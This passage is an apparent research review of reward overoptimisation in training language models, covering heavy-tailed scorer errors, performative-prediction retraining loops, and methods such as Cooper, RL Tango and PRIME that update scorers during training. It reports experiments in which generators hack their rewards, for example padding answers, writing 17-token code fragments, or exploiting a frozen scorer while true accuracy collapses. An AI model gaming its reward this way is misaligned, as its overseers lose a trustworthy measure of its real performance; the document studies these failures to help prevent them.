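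### When more selection makes things worse

Rare, very large scoring errors can make the selected patch worse as the batch grows. Suppose one patch in 1,000 has a feature that earns it an enormous score regardless of its quality. A batch of eight contains such a patch 0.8% of the time, a batch of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time, and a batch of 5,000 contains one 99% of the time. Ordinary scores therefore usually determine the winner in small batches, but in very large ones a patch with this feature nearly always wins, and the result is no better than a random choice.

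In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the limits for several kinds of error. They assume that quality has a maximum and, in the first three rows, that the error is independent of quality.

| Error in the score | Quality of the choice as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, where large errors are more common | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, where extreme errors are more common still | Eventually returns to the average |
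| Normal, but largest for the worst outputs | Can fall below the average |

A KL penalty doesn't remove the danger from heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely moving from its starting version and without improving in quality. It only needs to produce a hugely overrated output very occasionally. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a generator.

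Real scorers have mostly looked safer than this. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models whose scores appeared light-tailed, although one model's result on random text was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scorer and found few declines, all in code generation. However, that data had only 32 answers per prompt, and a feature found in one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 3% of such batches. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite batch can rule out a decline at larger sizes.

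Training can also worsen performance on the task, because it makes the outputs that the scorer overrates more common. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator for 400 steps against a frozen and deliberately simple scorer of Python code. The score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, but the reward from running the tests peaked at 0.617 and ended at 0.063. By then, the generator was writing fragments of about 17 tokens. This was a single run, and a better scorer might have delayed the decline.

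### Rewards for answers about images

Many checks for questions about images use only text, so they take little compute and are easy to satisfy. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards with judgments from an "oracle", a 235-billion-parameter model that took no part in this training.

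When the reward depended only on the answer's form, the smallest model's reward rose steadily while its answers got worse. By the end, its answers scored 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than the starting version's. The table shows how often the oracle classed an answer as reward hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
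| Form and keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| The same, with a keyword check for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters, the form-only reward made 54.9% of answers worse than before training. A better reward raised average quality at all four model sizes but still made 26.4% of the largest model's answers worse.

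Adding a check for visual evidence made the results slightly worse, because a model could satisfy it by naming objects without looking properly at the image. On a separate chart task, a language-model judge of visual evidence reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether extra evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in task as well as check, and the chart judge was the same model they used as the oracle.

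They also argue that training created new failures, because hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. This measure doesn't exclude cases where the starting model's answer was already a hack, so the fall in average quality is better evidence of harm. The oracle belongs to the same model family as the generators, so it may share some of their mistakes.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

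The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that checks must therefore develop together with the generator. Its experiments partly support this. Without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean passes fell sharply. Clean passes did not fall sharply when the team used a monitor and kept updating it.

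The team didn't compare the updated monitor with one left unchanged after the first round, so the gain could come from having a monitor at all rather than from updating it. The team's work on web pages also shows that a better check can help without repeated updates. Judges that saw only code and screenshots led the generator to write longer and longer code, while a judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results with stable length. The paper lists training an evaluator and a generator together as future work.

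Other studies give the thesis some support. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. They also describe judges that researchers retrained to resist known tricks. The retraining prevented all eight collapses in the tests, but a further search found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. It is still a hypothesis that checks that use a reference answer also weaken as generators improve.

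Reddy M and Karmakar compared fixed and updated scorers more directly. When they refitted their simple scorer every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of recent outputs, the final test reward was 0.397, compared with 0.063 for the fixed scorer. The tests never changed, so the result supports updating a learned scorer but doesn't show that every fixed reward fails.

The word "no" in the thesis is stronger than the evidence supports. Yao and colleagues found less hacking in larger models under the same fixed reward, although a larger model isn't the same as one trained for longer. In Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong programs that incomplete programming tests accepted had not risen after 800 steps of training. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. The theorem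 rules out a perfect general check of software, but it doesn't imply that a particular check gets worse as generators improve.

Formal proof is the hardest case for the thesis, because Lean's proof checker is fixed and a stronger generator is no more able to get a false proof accepted than a weak one. The weakness is in translating the problem into a formal statement, which can leave out what its author meant. One audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved.

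Updating a check also requires new information about what is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that a team can't get this information from the check's own verdicts. The test results, and therefore the training records, would be the same whether all the passing patches were correct or some were wrong. The team has to audit some of the patches that passed.

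## Retraining in rounds: when it settles and when it does not

Suppose that every month the software team audits its passing patches and retrains the scorer on the corrected results. Each new scorer changes what the generator writes, which changes the results the team trains on the next month. After several rounds the scorer may stop changing, or each retraining may undo the one before it.

Researchers study such loops under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

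### A toy case

The following toy case reduces the scorer to one number. The scorer gives each answer a bonus for length, and w is the size of the bonus. Each round, the team refits w to the true benefit of a little more length in the latest answers. That benefit falls as w rises, because the generator pads more when length earns more:

new w = 1 − k × old w

Here k measures how strongly the generator responds to the bonus.

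| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.488 |
| Later | Settles at 2/3 | Swings ever wider |

In both columns, the first refit uses answers with no padding, so extra length looks valuable. The generator then pads its answers, and the second refit gives length a much lower value. With k at 0.5, each round halves that value's distance from the balance point of 2/3. With k at 1.2, the balance point is 0.455, but each round lands on the other side of it and 1.2 times as far away. The scorer therefore rewards length one month and penalises it the next, although every refit was correct for its own data.

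### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues describe the general problem with a distribution map. For any setting θ of the scorer's parameters, D(θ) is the data that appear once the team puts that scorer to use. Retraining then follows the rule

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

They call this repeated risk minimisation. A scorer is performatively stable if the rule leaves it unchanged. Their main theorem guarantees that retraining will reach a single stable point, from any start, if

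sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

- **Sensitivity** is how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one dataset into the other.
- **Strong convexity** is how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. With a steep curve, a small change in the data can't shift the best parameters far.
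- **Smoothness** is a limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or parameter moves. A larger value means a less smooth loss.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity. In the toy case with squared error, strong convexity and smoothness are both 2 and the sensitivity is k, so the theorem guarantees convergence when k is below 1.

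Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Retraining may still settle when the sensitivity condition isn't met, because the theorem covers the worst case for a given sensitivity.

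A team with a large scorer can't look up these quantities, because the loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights and nobody knows the distribution map in advance. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample version allows only half the sensitivity and needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features in each data point. For a scorer of text or code, the theorem is useful mainly because it identifies what makes a loop unstable, namely a generator that reacts strongly to small changes in the scorer.

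### What the scorer changes

A scorer can affect its data in two ways. In the software team's loop, it changes which patches the generator writes, but a given patch passes or fails the same tests whatever its score. When users supply the results, the scorer may also change the outcome for a given output. If a video platform predicts a long watch time for a video, it will display that video more prominently, and people will watch it more.

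The first effect alone needn't cause instability. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that changing how common each kind of input is doesn't affect the best prediction for any one kind, as long as every kind remains in the data. If deletion patches pass 70% of the time, that rate is the same whether they make up half the file or a hundredth of it. A patch scorer with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit every kind separately would be right after one round.

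The toy scorer swings because it can only fit a straight line. The true relation between length and quality is a curve, because the first few words of padding help more than later ones. Each refit matches the curve's slope at the generator's current length. A scorer that could represent the whole curve would stop swinging once its data covered enough lengths. Real scorers are far more flexible, but their data still has gaps for the kinds of output that the generator has stopped producing or the team has stopped testing.

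### A stable scorer beside a mediocre generator

Settling means that the scorer fits its data, but the generator can still be poor when this happens. We can extend the toy case to measure this. Suppose the generator adds k × w units of padding, and something like a KL penalty keeps it from adding more. Suppose also that each further unit of padding is worth 1 minus the padding so far. The total benefit then peaks at 0.5, when the padding reaches 1.

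With k at 0.5, the scorer settles at w = 2/3 and the generator adds a third of a unit of padding. The total benefit is 0.28, or 56% of the maximum. The scorer is exactly right about the value of a little more length, so retraining never changes it, and the answers stay too short. A bonus of 2 would bring the generator to the best length. But more length has no value at that point, so the scorer would be wrong and the next retraining would remove the bonus.

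Calibration doesn't help either. If 30% of a generator's patches work and the scorer can't tell which, a score of 0.3 for every patch is perfectly calibrated but useless for training, because no patch scores above another.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers: "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A team can test for stability by collecting fresh results, retraining and seeing whether the scorer changes. Those results give little evidence of how the generator would perform under a scorer the team has never used. The scorer that underrated short patches, for example, could pass the test.

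Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces and may differ from the stable model. Suppose a case has a 70% chance of success, and each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the true chance by 0.2 points, perhaps because engineers try harder on patches with high scores. The stable prediction is 75%, and 75% of cases then succeed. The formulas for their coin-tossing example give an optimal prediction of 83%, although only 77% of cases then succeed. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction. Overconfidence lowers the error here because it makes the outcomes easier to predict.

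Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It raises the success rate in this example, but it can also lower it. A calibrated scorer has a squared error of 0.25 on patches that pass half the time and 0.05 on patches that pass 5% of the time. If the team tried several scorers in live use and kept the one with the lowest prediction error, it could end up with the scorer whose generator fails most consistently. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for such scorers, because it treats each round's data as given. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal points are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. But both points are defined by prediction accuracy, so the team has to measure the quality of the generator's work separately.

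### Damping the swings

The simplest way to stabilize a loop is to keep some old data, as Optimas does with its buffer of earlier pairs. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that the existing guarantees for retraining on the latest data alone can't be improved without further assumptions. They also proved that training on an equal mixture of the last two rounds' data converges for a wider class of problems, raising the limit on their version of the sensitivity ratio from 1 to about 1.155. They measure sensitivity by the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. They have proofs for mixtures of more rounds too, but two rounds give the best guarantee so far.

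Another remedy is to penalize large scores. Hardt adds δ × score² to the squared-error loss, which divides every refitted value by 1 + δ. Retraining then settles whenever |b| < 1 + δ, where b is the strength of the feedback from the old model to the new data. The toy case with k = 1.2 has b = −1.2, so any δ above 0.2 is enough. The next table applies these remedies to that case.

| Round | Latest data only | Last two rounds | All rounds | Latest data, δ = 0.5 |
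|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −0.49 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Later | Never settles | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.370 |

Pooling every round works best in this toy case. It settles for any k, though the early swings can be very large when k is large. The penalty settles at too small a value, which does no harm if the team uses the scorer only to rank outputs and every score shrinks by the same proportion.

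Hardt also shows how to find the stable point without waiting for the loop to settle. In the unstable column, w goes from 0 to 1 and then to −0.2, so the changes are +1 and −1.2. Their ratio gives b = −1.2, so two rounds of this diverging run are enough to calculate the stable point, 1/(1 − b), or 0.455. The calculation requires almost noiseless results and constant feedback, and Hardt shows that it does not work in general if users or the environment change between rounds.

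Hardt's broader thesis is that retraining tends to find the "stable signal", the part of the results that doesn't depend on the model. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on its own ranking and 10% on the quality of items, repeated retraining will still eventually rank by quality. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so about half is left after seven rounds. When feedback is positive, rescaling the model to a fixed size after every round gives the right ranking however strong the feedback is. That result doesn't cover the toy case, where the feedback is negative.

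This is more encouraging than the earlier theory, which covered only weak feedback, but a stable signal isn't necessarily a good one. Meta's users, for example, would probably give hearts to well-timed goodbyes no matter which model wrote them.

The ranking can also be wrong when feedback is stronger for some outputs than for others. Suppose one kind of reply has a stable signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2, while another has a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.6. Hardt's formula, signal / (1 − feedback), gives stable scores of 0.63 and 1.0, so the worse kind ranks first. A penalty with δ = 2 happens to restore the right order, with scores of 0.18 and 0.17, but a team that didn't know the two feedback strengths wouldn't know how large a penalty to choose.

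Pooling doesn't always help either. Hardt applies the theory to language models that train partly on their own output. If 10% of each round's data is fresh human text and the model trains only on the latest round, its error halves about every seven rounds. If the model also trains on all its earlier output, each further halving eventually requires about 1,000 times as many total rounds, because the pool retains every earlier model's mistakes. A scorer's pool doesn't have this problem if each label comes from a reliable test, because a patch that failed its tests is still correctly labeled a failure in later rounds.

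### Four rounds with a gold scorer

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues show which of these ideas carry over to language models. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a large gold scorer stood in for human judges. It had 7 billion parameters, the trained scorers had 70 million or 160 million, and the generator had 410 million. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
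2. The gold scorer chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new scorer on the choices, always from the same starting weights.
4. They trained the generator against the new scorer for 6,000 steps.
5. Every 300 steps, they compared the two scorers' ratings on 2,000 instructions that neither training process had used.

They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four. One run of all four rounds took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, which is why the models were small.

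The researchers varied three choices that any team running such a loop has to make.

| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new scorer | Latest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything |
| Score for the generator | Latest scorer; average or lowest score of all scorers so far; one scorer with averaged weights | Little difference with small scorers |
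| Starting point for the generator | Original weights; last round's weights; a point between the two | Original weights |

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, and the advantage was clearest when the generator had moved between 50 and 200 nats from its start. This was partly because the pooled scorer had more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round while the others had 1,000. The fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the quantity of data probably mattered more than the mixture. Wolf and colleagues don't report a scorer trained on 4,000 comparisons from a single round, which would have settled the question.

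With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining the models from several rounds worked no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, taking either the average or the lowest of their scores gave much better results, which by the fourth round came close to those from pooling the data. Both methods also take more computation, because every old reward model has to rate every new answer.

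Runs that continued from the last round's generator overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while runs that chose data the same way but started fresh improved every round. The generator's outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a point between the old and new weights improved the average from round to round, but the worst runs still didn't recover. The drawback of restarting is that the generator loses what it learned in the previous round.

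With pooled data and fresh starts, the gap between the trained scorer's ratings and the gold scorer's shrank each round. Averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in training, so the researchers also compared the full spread of the two scorers' ratings. Within each round, this mismatch fell at first, then rose as the generator moved far from its start. It rose fastest in the first round, but even the fourth scorer eventually became unreliable.

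Wolf and colleagues argue that the convergence theorem doesn't cover this kind of training. They accept that the framework fits, since each scorer leads to a generator, which produces the next scorer's data. But the theorem requires a small change in the scorer to cause only a small change in the data, and reinforcement learning can turn a small change in scores into a very different generator.

The generator that maximises the KL-penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability × exp(score/β), where β is the penalty strength. The experiments set β to 0.0001, so raising one answer's score by 0.001 would multiply its odds by about 22,000. With β at 0.1, the same change would raise them by 1%. Training for 6,000 steps doesn't reach that maximum, so the generator's real response is weaker. Still, the formula suggests that a stronger KL penalty should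 make the loop more stable, as well as limiting overoptimisation within each round. The experiments kept the penalty constant, so they don't test this.

The four rounds that the team ran with fresh starts had no wild swings, even without the guarantee. But the conditions were favourable, because the gold scorer's preferences never changed and it judged every pair. The experiment therefore supports retraining as a way to fix a stale scorer, but it doesn't show what happens when users' tastes shift or when a gate hides some of the pipeline's results.

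### Reusing old labels

Every round in that experiment needed 1,000 new judgements. Several methods are meant to keep a scorer accurate on new outputs without new labels. Researchers developed the idea earlier in protein design, where each label requires a laboratory measurement.

In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) consider a team with a fixed set of measured proteins. An "oracle", acting as the scorer, predicts whether a protein will have the desired property. A search model, acting as the generator, proposes proteins that the oracle rates highly. The search soon reaches proteins unlike any the team has measured, and the oracle may be badly wrong about them.

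They treat this as a game in which the search model's objective is to raise the oracle's rating, and the oracle's is to minimise its average error on the search model's current proposals, which they call the oracle gap. Nobody can measure this gap without new experiments, but retraining the oracle on the old measurements, weighted by p_new / p_old, can reduce an upper bound on it. Swaminathan and Joachims use the same ratio. Here p_new is a protein's probability under the current search model, and p_old is its probability in the original data.

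Retraining the oracle this way after each search step focuses it on measured proteins that resemble the current proposals. Fannjiang and Listgarten report that this tended to improve the designs and otherwise did not make them worse.

Reweighting leaves fewer and fewer measurements with much influence on the oracle. They track this with the effective sample size, (Σ weight)² / Σ weight². If 990 of 1,000 proteins have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 14. A fixed oracle uses all the data but fits the wrong region, while a fully reweighted one fits the right region with very little data. They suggest flattening the weights, keeping the search close to the measured proteins, or skipping the retraining when the effective sample is too small.

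Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same weighting to language models. They weight each labelled pair of answers by the product of the two answers' probability ratios. If the current generator is twice as likely as the original to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. They show that a scorer trained without weights can remain wrong for the current generator even with unlimited old labels. A scorer that can't represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best on the kinds of answers in its training data, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

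One study trained generators in stages of 100,000 samples and retrained the scorer on the reweighted labels between stages. An 8-billion-parameter gold scorer served as the judge. On a summarising task, the judge preferred the generator's summary to a reference more often after three stages than after standard reinforcement learning, by 9 to 28 percentage points across four generators. On a chatbot task, the gain was about 3 points for each of two generators. Only the smallest generator on the summarising task was run with more than one random seed.

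These gains don't show that reweighting works as the theory describes. The researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a ratio of one million became 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the previous stage's generator instead of the original, and this change accounted for most of the two-stage gain in a single-seed comparison. Standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted scorer gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

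The method also continues from the last generator, which was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Its default penalty strength of 0.05 is a likely reason for the difference. That is 500 times theirs, although the two teams' scores may be on different scales. A generator that hasn't overoptimised badly in one stage is a safer starting point for the next.

### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

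A team that doesn't know the probabilities behind its old data can't calculate these weights, but it can still collect new outputs without labels. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), trains one language model with two small output layers. The first is an ordinary scorer, trained on the old labelled pairs. The second, called the critic, learns to measure the distance between the model's internal representations of old and new outputs. Training then adjusts those representations to shrink the distance, so that the features that separate good answers from bad ones in the old data should also separate them in the new data.

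Wu and Choudhury tested this in a training loop with prompts that may look harmful, where the right response is sometimes to help and sometimes to refuse. After each training pass, they sampled answers from the current generator and adapted the scorer to them without labels. Across three seeds, the generator improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a frozen scorer.

In their other tests, new labels helped much more when the new outputs differed greatly from the old. With only ten labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers, DIAL raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% by using a large unlabelled set of the same kind. But when they moved a scorer from short fragments of arguments to whole student essays, its correlation with human marks was 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a scorer trained on marked essays.

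The method can also align the old and new sets in the wrong way. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a scorer that learns to pick a vegetable from among fruit and then has to pick a fruit from among vegetables. It can align the two sets even if it has learned only to avoid fruit. It then picks a vegetable in the new task and is wrong every time. In the software team's loop, the generator might learn to put a reassuring comment on broken patches. If good patches in the old data also had such comments, the alignment could group the broken patches with the good ones. If none of the new patches had test results, nothing in the training would correct the mistake. The method also adds a second, adversarial training process, which the researchers say can be unstable.

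### How far to trust a score on a new design

Sometimes a team can't make its scorer accurate but can estimate how wrong it may be. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers this problem in protein design and defines feedback covariate shift. In this kind of shift, the team's data determine which new proteins it proposes, so the new proteins aren't independent of the data. The relation between a protein and its true properties stays fixed, because nature determines it.

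Their method gives a range of plausible values for a new design. It tries each possible value in turn:

1. Add the new design to the data with that value as its supposed measurement.
2. For each protein in the enlarged set, train the model on all the others and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by how much more likely the design process is to propose that protein than the original sampling was.
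4. Keep the value if the new design's error isn't unusually large among the weighted errors.

A 90% range built this way contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any prediction model and any amount of data. The 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole process, so the range for a particular protein may be less reliable. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the ranges to decide how ambitious a design process should be, since more ambitious designs have higher predicted values but wider ranges.

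The direct calculation is infeasible for a large language model. With 1,000 past results and 100 possible values, it takes about 100,000 rounds of training, and the weights also require the generator's probabilities under each version of the data. The guarantee suits a pipeline with fixed tests, where a patch's result doesn't depend on its score. It doesn't hold for users whose reactions change as they get used to the product, because the relation between an output and its result then changes too.

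## Updating a separate scorer while the generator trains

Each scorer in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was used for 6,000 steps of the generator's training, and even the fourth became unreliable before its round ended. A team can shorten the rounds until the scorer gets a small update after every batch or so of new outputs. This keeps the scorer from falling far behind the generator, but its labels have to arrive just as fast, which rules out human judges.

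Researchers have therefore tried continuous updating mainly where correctness labels can come from an external check, meaning a source that training can't change, such as a reference answer to a mathematics problem. The software team's tests could serve as this check because they finish in minutes, but its engineers' decisions to merge take days, which is too slow. The systems below use separate models for the generator and the scorer, although other designs use one model for both.

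### One training step in Cooper

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update both the generator and the scorer at every step in *Cooper*. They started from a weakness they found in Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference, which is that it rejects many correct solutions. When they tested it on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it rejected the other 204 correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse an unusual format, so its recall was only 63%.

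A learned scorer copes better with unusual formats. Theirs, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the generator's solution. They first trained it on 58,700 solutions for which Math-Verify and a second language model had agreed on the label. It judged 89.4% of the test solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for the rule. Cooper uses the rule to train the scorer and the scorer to train the generator:

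1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each question.
2. The scorer gives each solution a number between 0 and 1.
3. Cooper subtracts the group's average score from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes solutions with positive results more likely and the rest less likely, with a small KL penalty.
4. For each question, it picks at random one solution that the rule accepts. This is the positive example.
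5. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the rule doesn't reject the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The result is the negative example.
6. The scorer trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. If a question yields no valid pair, Cooper skips it.

The division in step 3 comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the best solution gets +1.13. If the generator instead fails a hard question four times and its wrong solutions score 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the best one gets +1.34. The generator learns at least as much from a meaningless difference between wrong solutions as from a real difference between good and bad ones. A pass-or-fail check would give all four wrong solutions a zero, so the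 generator would learn nothing from them.

The low recall in step 4 does little harm because the scorer needs only one correct solution per question. However, the 96% precision comes from a test in which half the solutions were correct. If only one solution in ten is correct and the rule makes errors at the same rates, precision falls to 72%, so more than a quarter of the positive examples on such questions would be wrong.

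### A collapse prevented and a small gain

Hong and colleagues trained two small generators on 10,000 questions in three ways: with the rule as the reward, with a frozen VerifyRM, and with Cooper. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Generator | Before training | Rule only | Frozen scorer | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

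(The paper gives 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, but the five scores it lists for that run average 29.2%.)

With the frozen scorer, the Qwen generator reached 58% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before its accuracy dropped below 52% at around step 120. At the same time, its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, so a team watching only the reward would have missed the decline. By the end, the generator solved 29.7% of MATH-500, and its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems had fallen from 20.2% before training to 1.4%. Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5, and its generator finished at 58.05% on MATH-500. A team with a held-out test could therefore have stopped the frozen run early and had about the same accuracy on that test.

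Cooper outscored the rule alone by 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, but did slightly worse on two of the ten individual comparisons. Differences this small could reverse with new random seeds. The experiment is good evidence that updating the scorer prevented a collapse, but weak evidence that a team with a reliable rule needs a learned scorer.

### Negatives that the generator never wrote

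The frozen run failed because the generator produced solutions that the scorer overrated. Cooper's negative examples are correct solutions altered by the assistant, a copy of the model that the generator started from. Cooper doesn't show the scorer the overrated solutions and label them wrong, though that would be the obvious remedy. If the generator starts using a phrase that gets a high score without a correct answer, that phrase will reach the negative examples only if it also appears in a solution that the rule accepts.

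Cooper may still prevent hacking indirectly. A positive example and its rewrite have almost the same style, so the scorer can distinguish them only by checking the final answer against the reference. Training on such pairs could make it less sensitive to everything else, including tricks that were not in its training data. A scorer that keeps changing may also be harder to exploit, whatever it learns.

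Hong and colleagues don't separate these explanations. One control would train the scorer on the same number of rewritten pairs before the generator's training starts, then freeze it. If that scorer also stayed reliable, the extra training would explain the result, rather than the timing of the updates. Another control would use the generator's own high-scoring wrong solutions as negatives. The rule could help find these, although it also rejects some correct solutions.

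They report that the scorer's accuracy on their fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout training. This shows that the updates didn't erase what the scorer had already learned. It is weak evidence about hacking, because a frozen scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set can't change either, and the generator still learned to exploit the frozen scorer.

Cooper also gives the scorer no training pair from the hardest questions, where the rule accepts none of the 16 solutions. The generator still trains on the scorer's scores for those questions, and small scoring errors can then have a large effect, as the example of four wrong solutions shows.

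### A verifier trained by reinforcement learning

The scorer in *RL Tango* (2025) is a verifier, a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes its judgement in words. It marks each step of a solution correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole. It is trained without labels for the individual steps, using a reward when the verdict matches the result of comparing the final answer with the reference, and a smaller reward for following the required format.

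The generator's training signal has two parts:

signal = (1 − α) × result of the answer check + α × verifier's marks for the steps

Each step in a K-step solution earns +1/K or −1/K, which keeps the generator from collecting more reward by writing more steps. With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps and then is updated once for every three generator updates.

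Even with a reliable answer check, the verifier collapsed at first. The untrained generator got most problems wrong, so the verifier could earn a high reward by always answering "incorrect", and its marks for the steps became useless. The researchers fixed this by weighting each example by one over the square root of the size of its group, correct or incorrect. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one. Wrong solutions then have three times the total influence of correct ones instead of nine times.

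After 200 generator steps, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 46.1% with the verifier and 37.0% with the answer check alone. Results with two other training algorithms were similar. On MATH-500, the generator trained with the verifier matched the final accuracy of the check-only run after 60 generator steps, or about 120 steps counting the verifier's warm-up and updates.

The comparison with a frozen verifier is much weaker evidence. The researchers ran it only on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, with models of 1.5 billion parameters. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 steps, improved as α fell, and finished below a generator trained with no verifier. Because this verifier was inaccurate from the beginning, the result shows that bad step marks can slow learning, but not that a good verifier becomes less accurate as the generator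 changes. The researchers could have tested that by freezing a fully trained verifier and using it to train a new generator.

*RL Tango* also argues that the verifier is harder to hack because its judgements vary from one sample to the next. Random variation can make a weak trick harder for the generator to find, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the verifier marks confident-sounding steps as correct 80% of the time and equally good plain ones 60% of the time, the generator will still gain on average by sounding confident.

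### Step scores from final answers

Most scorers that rate individual steps are hard to keep current because they need new labels for the steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, put the cost of estimating such labels by repeated continuation at about ten times as many samples as scoring whole responses. Their method, PRIME, needs only a label for the final answer. It relies on a scorer from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines the score of a whole response as

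score = β × ln(p_scorer / p_reference)

The scorer and the reference are both language models, and each p is the probability that the model gives to the response. β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05 in PRIME. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Training on whole responses therefore gives each token its own score.

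Suppose the scorer assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does. That token adds 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, to the response's score. Forty such tokens bring the score to 1.39 if the other tokens add nothing, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 80%. If the answer turns out to be wrong, training lowers the total score, and the reduction is spread across the tokens.

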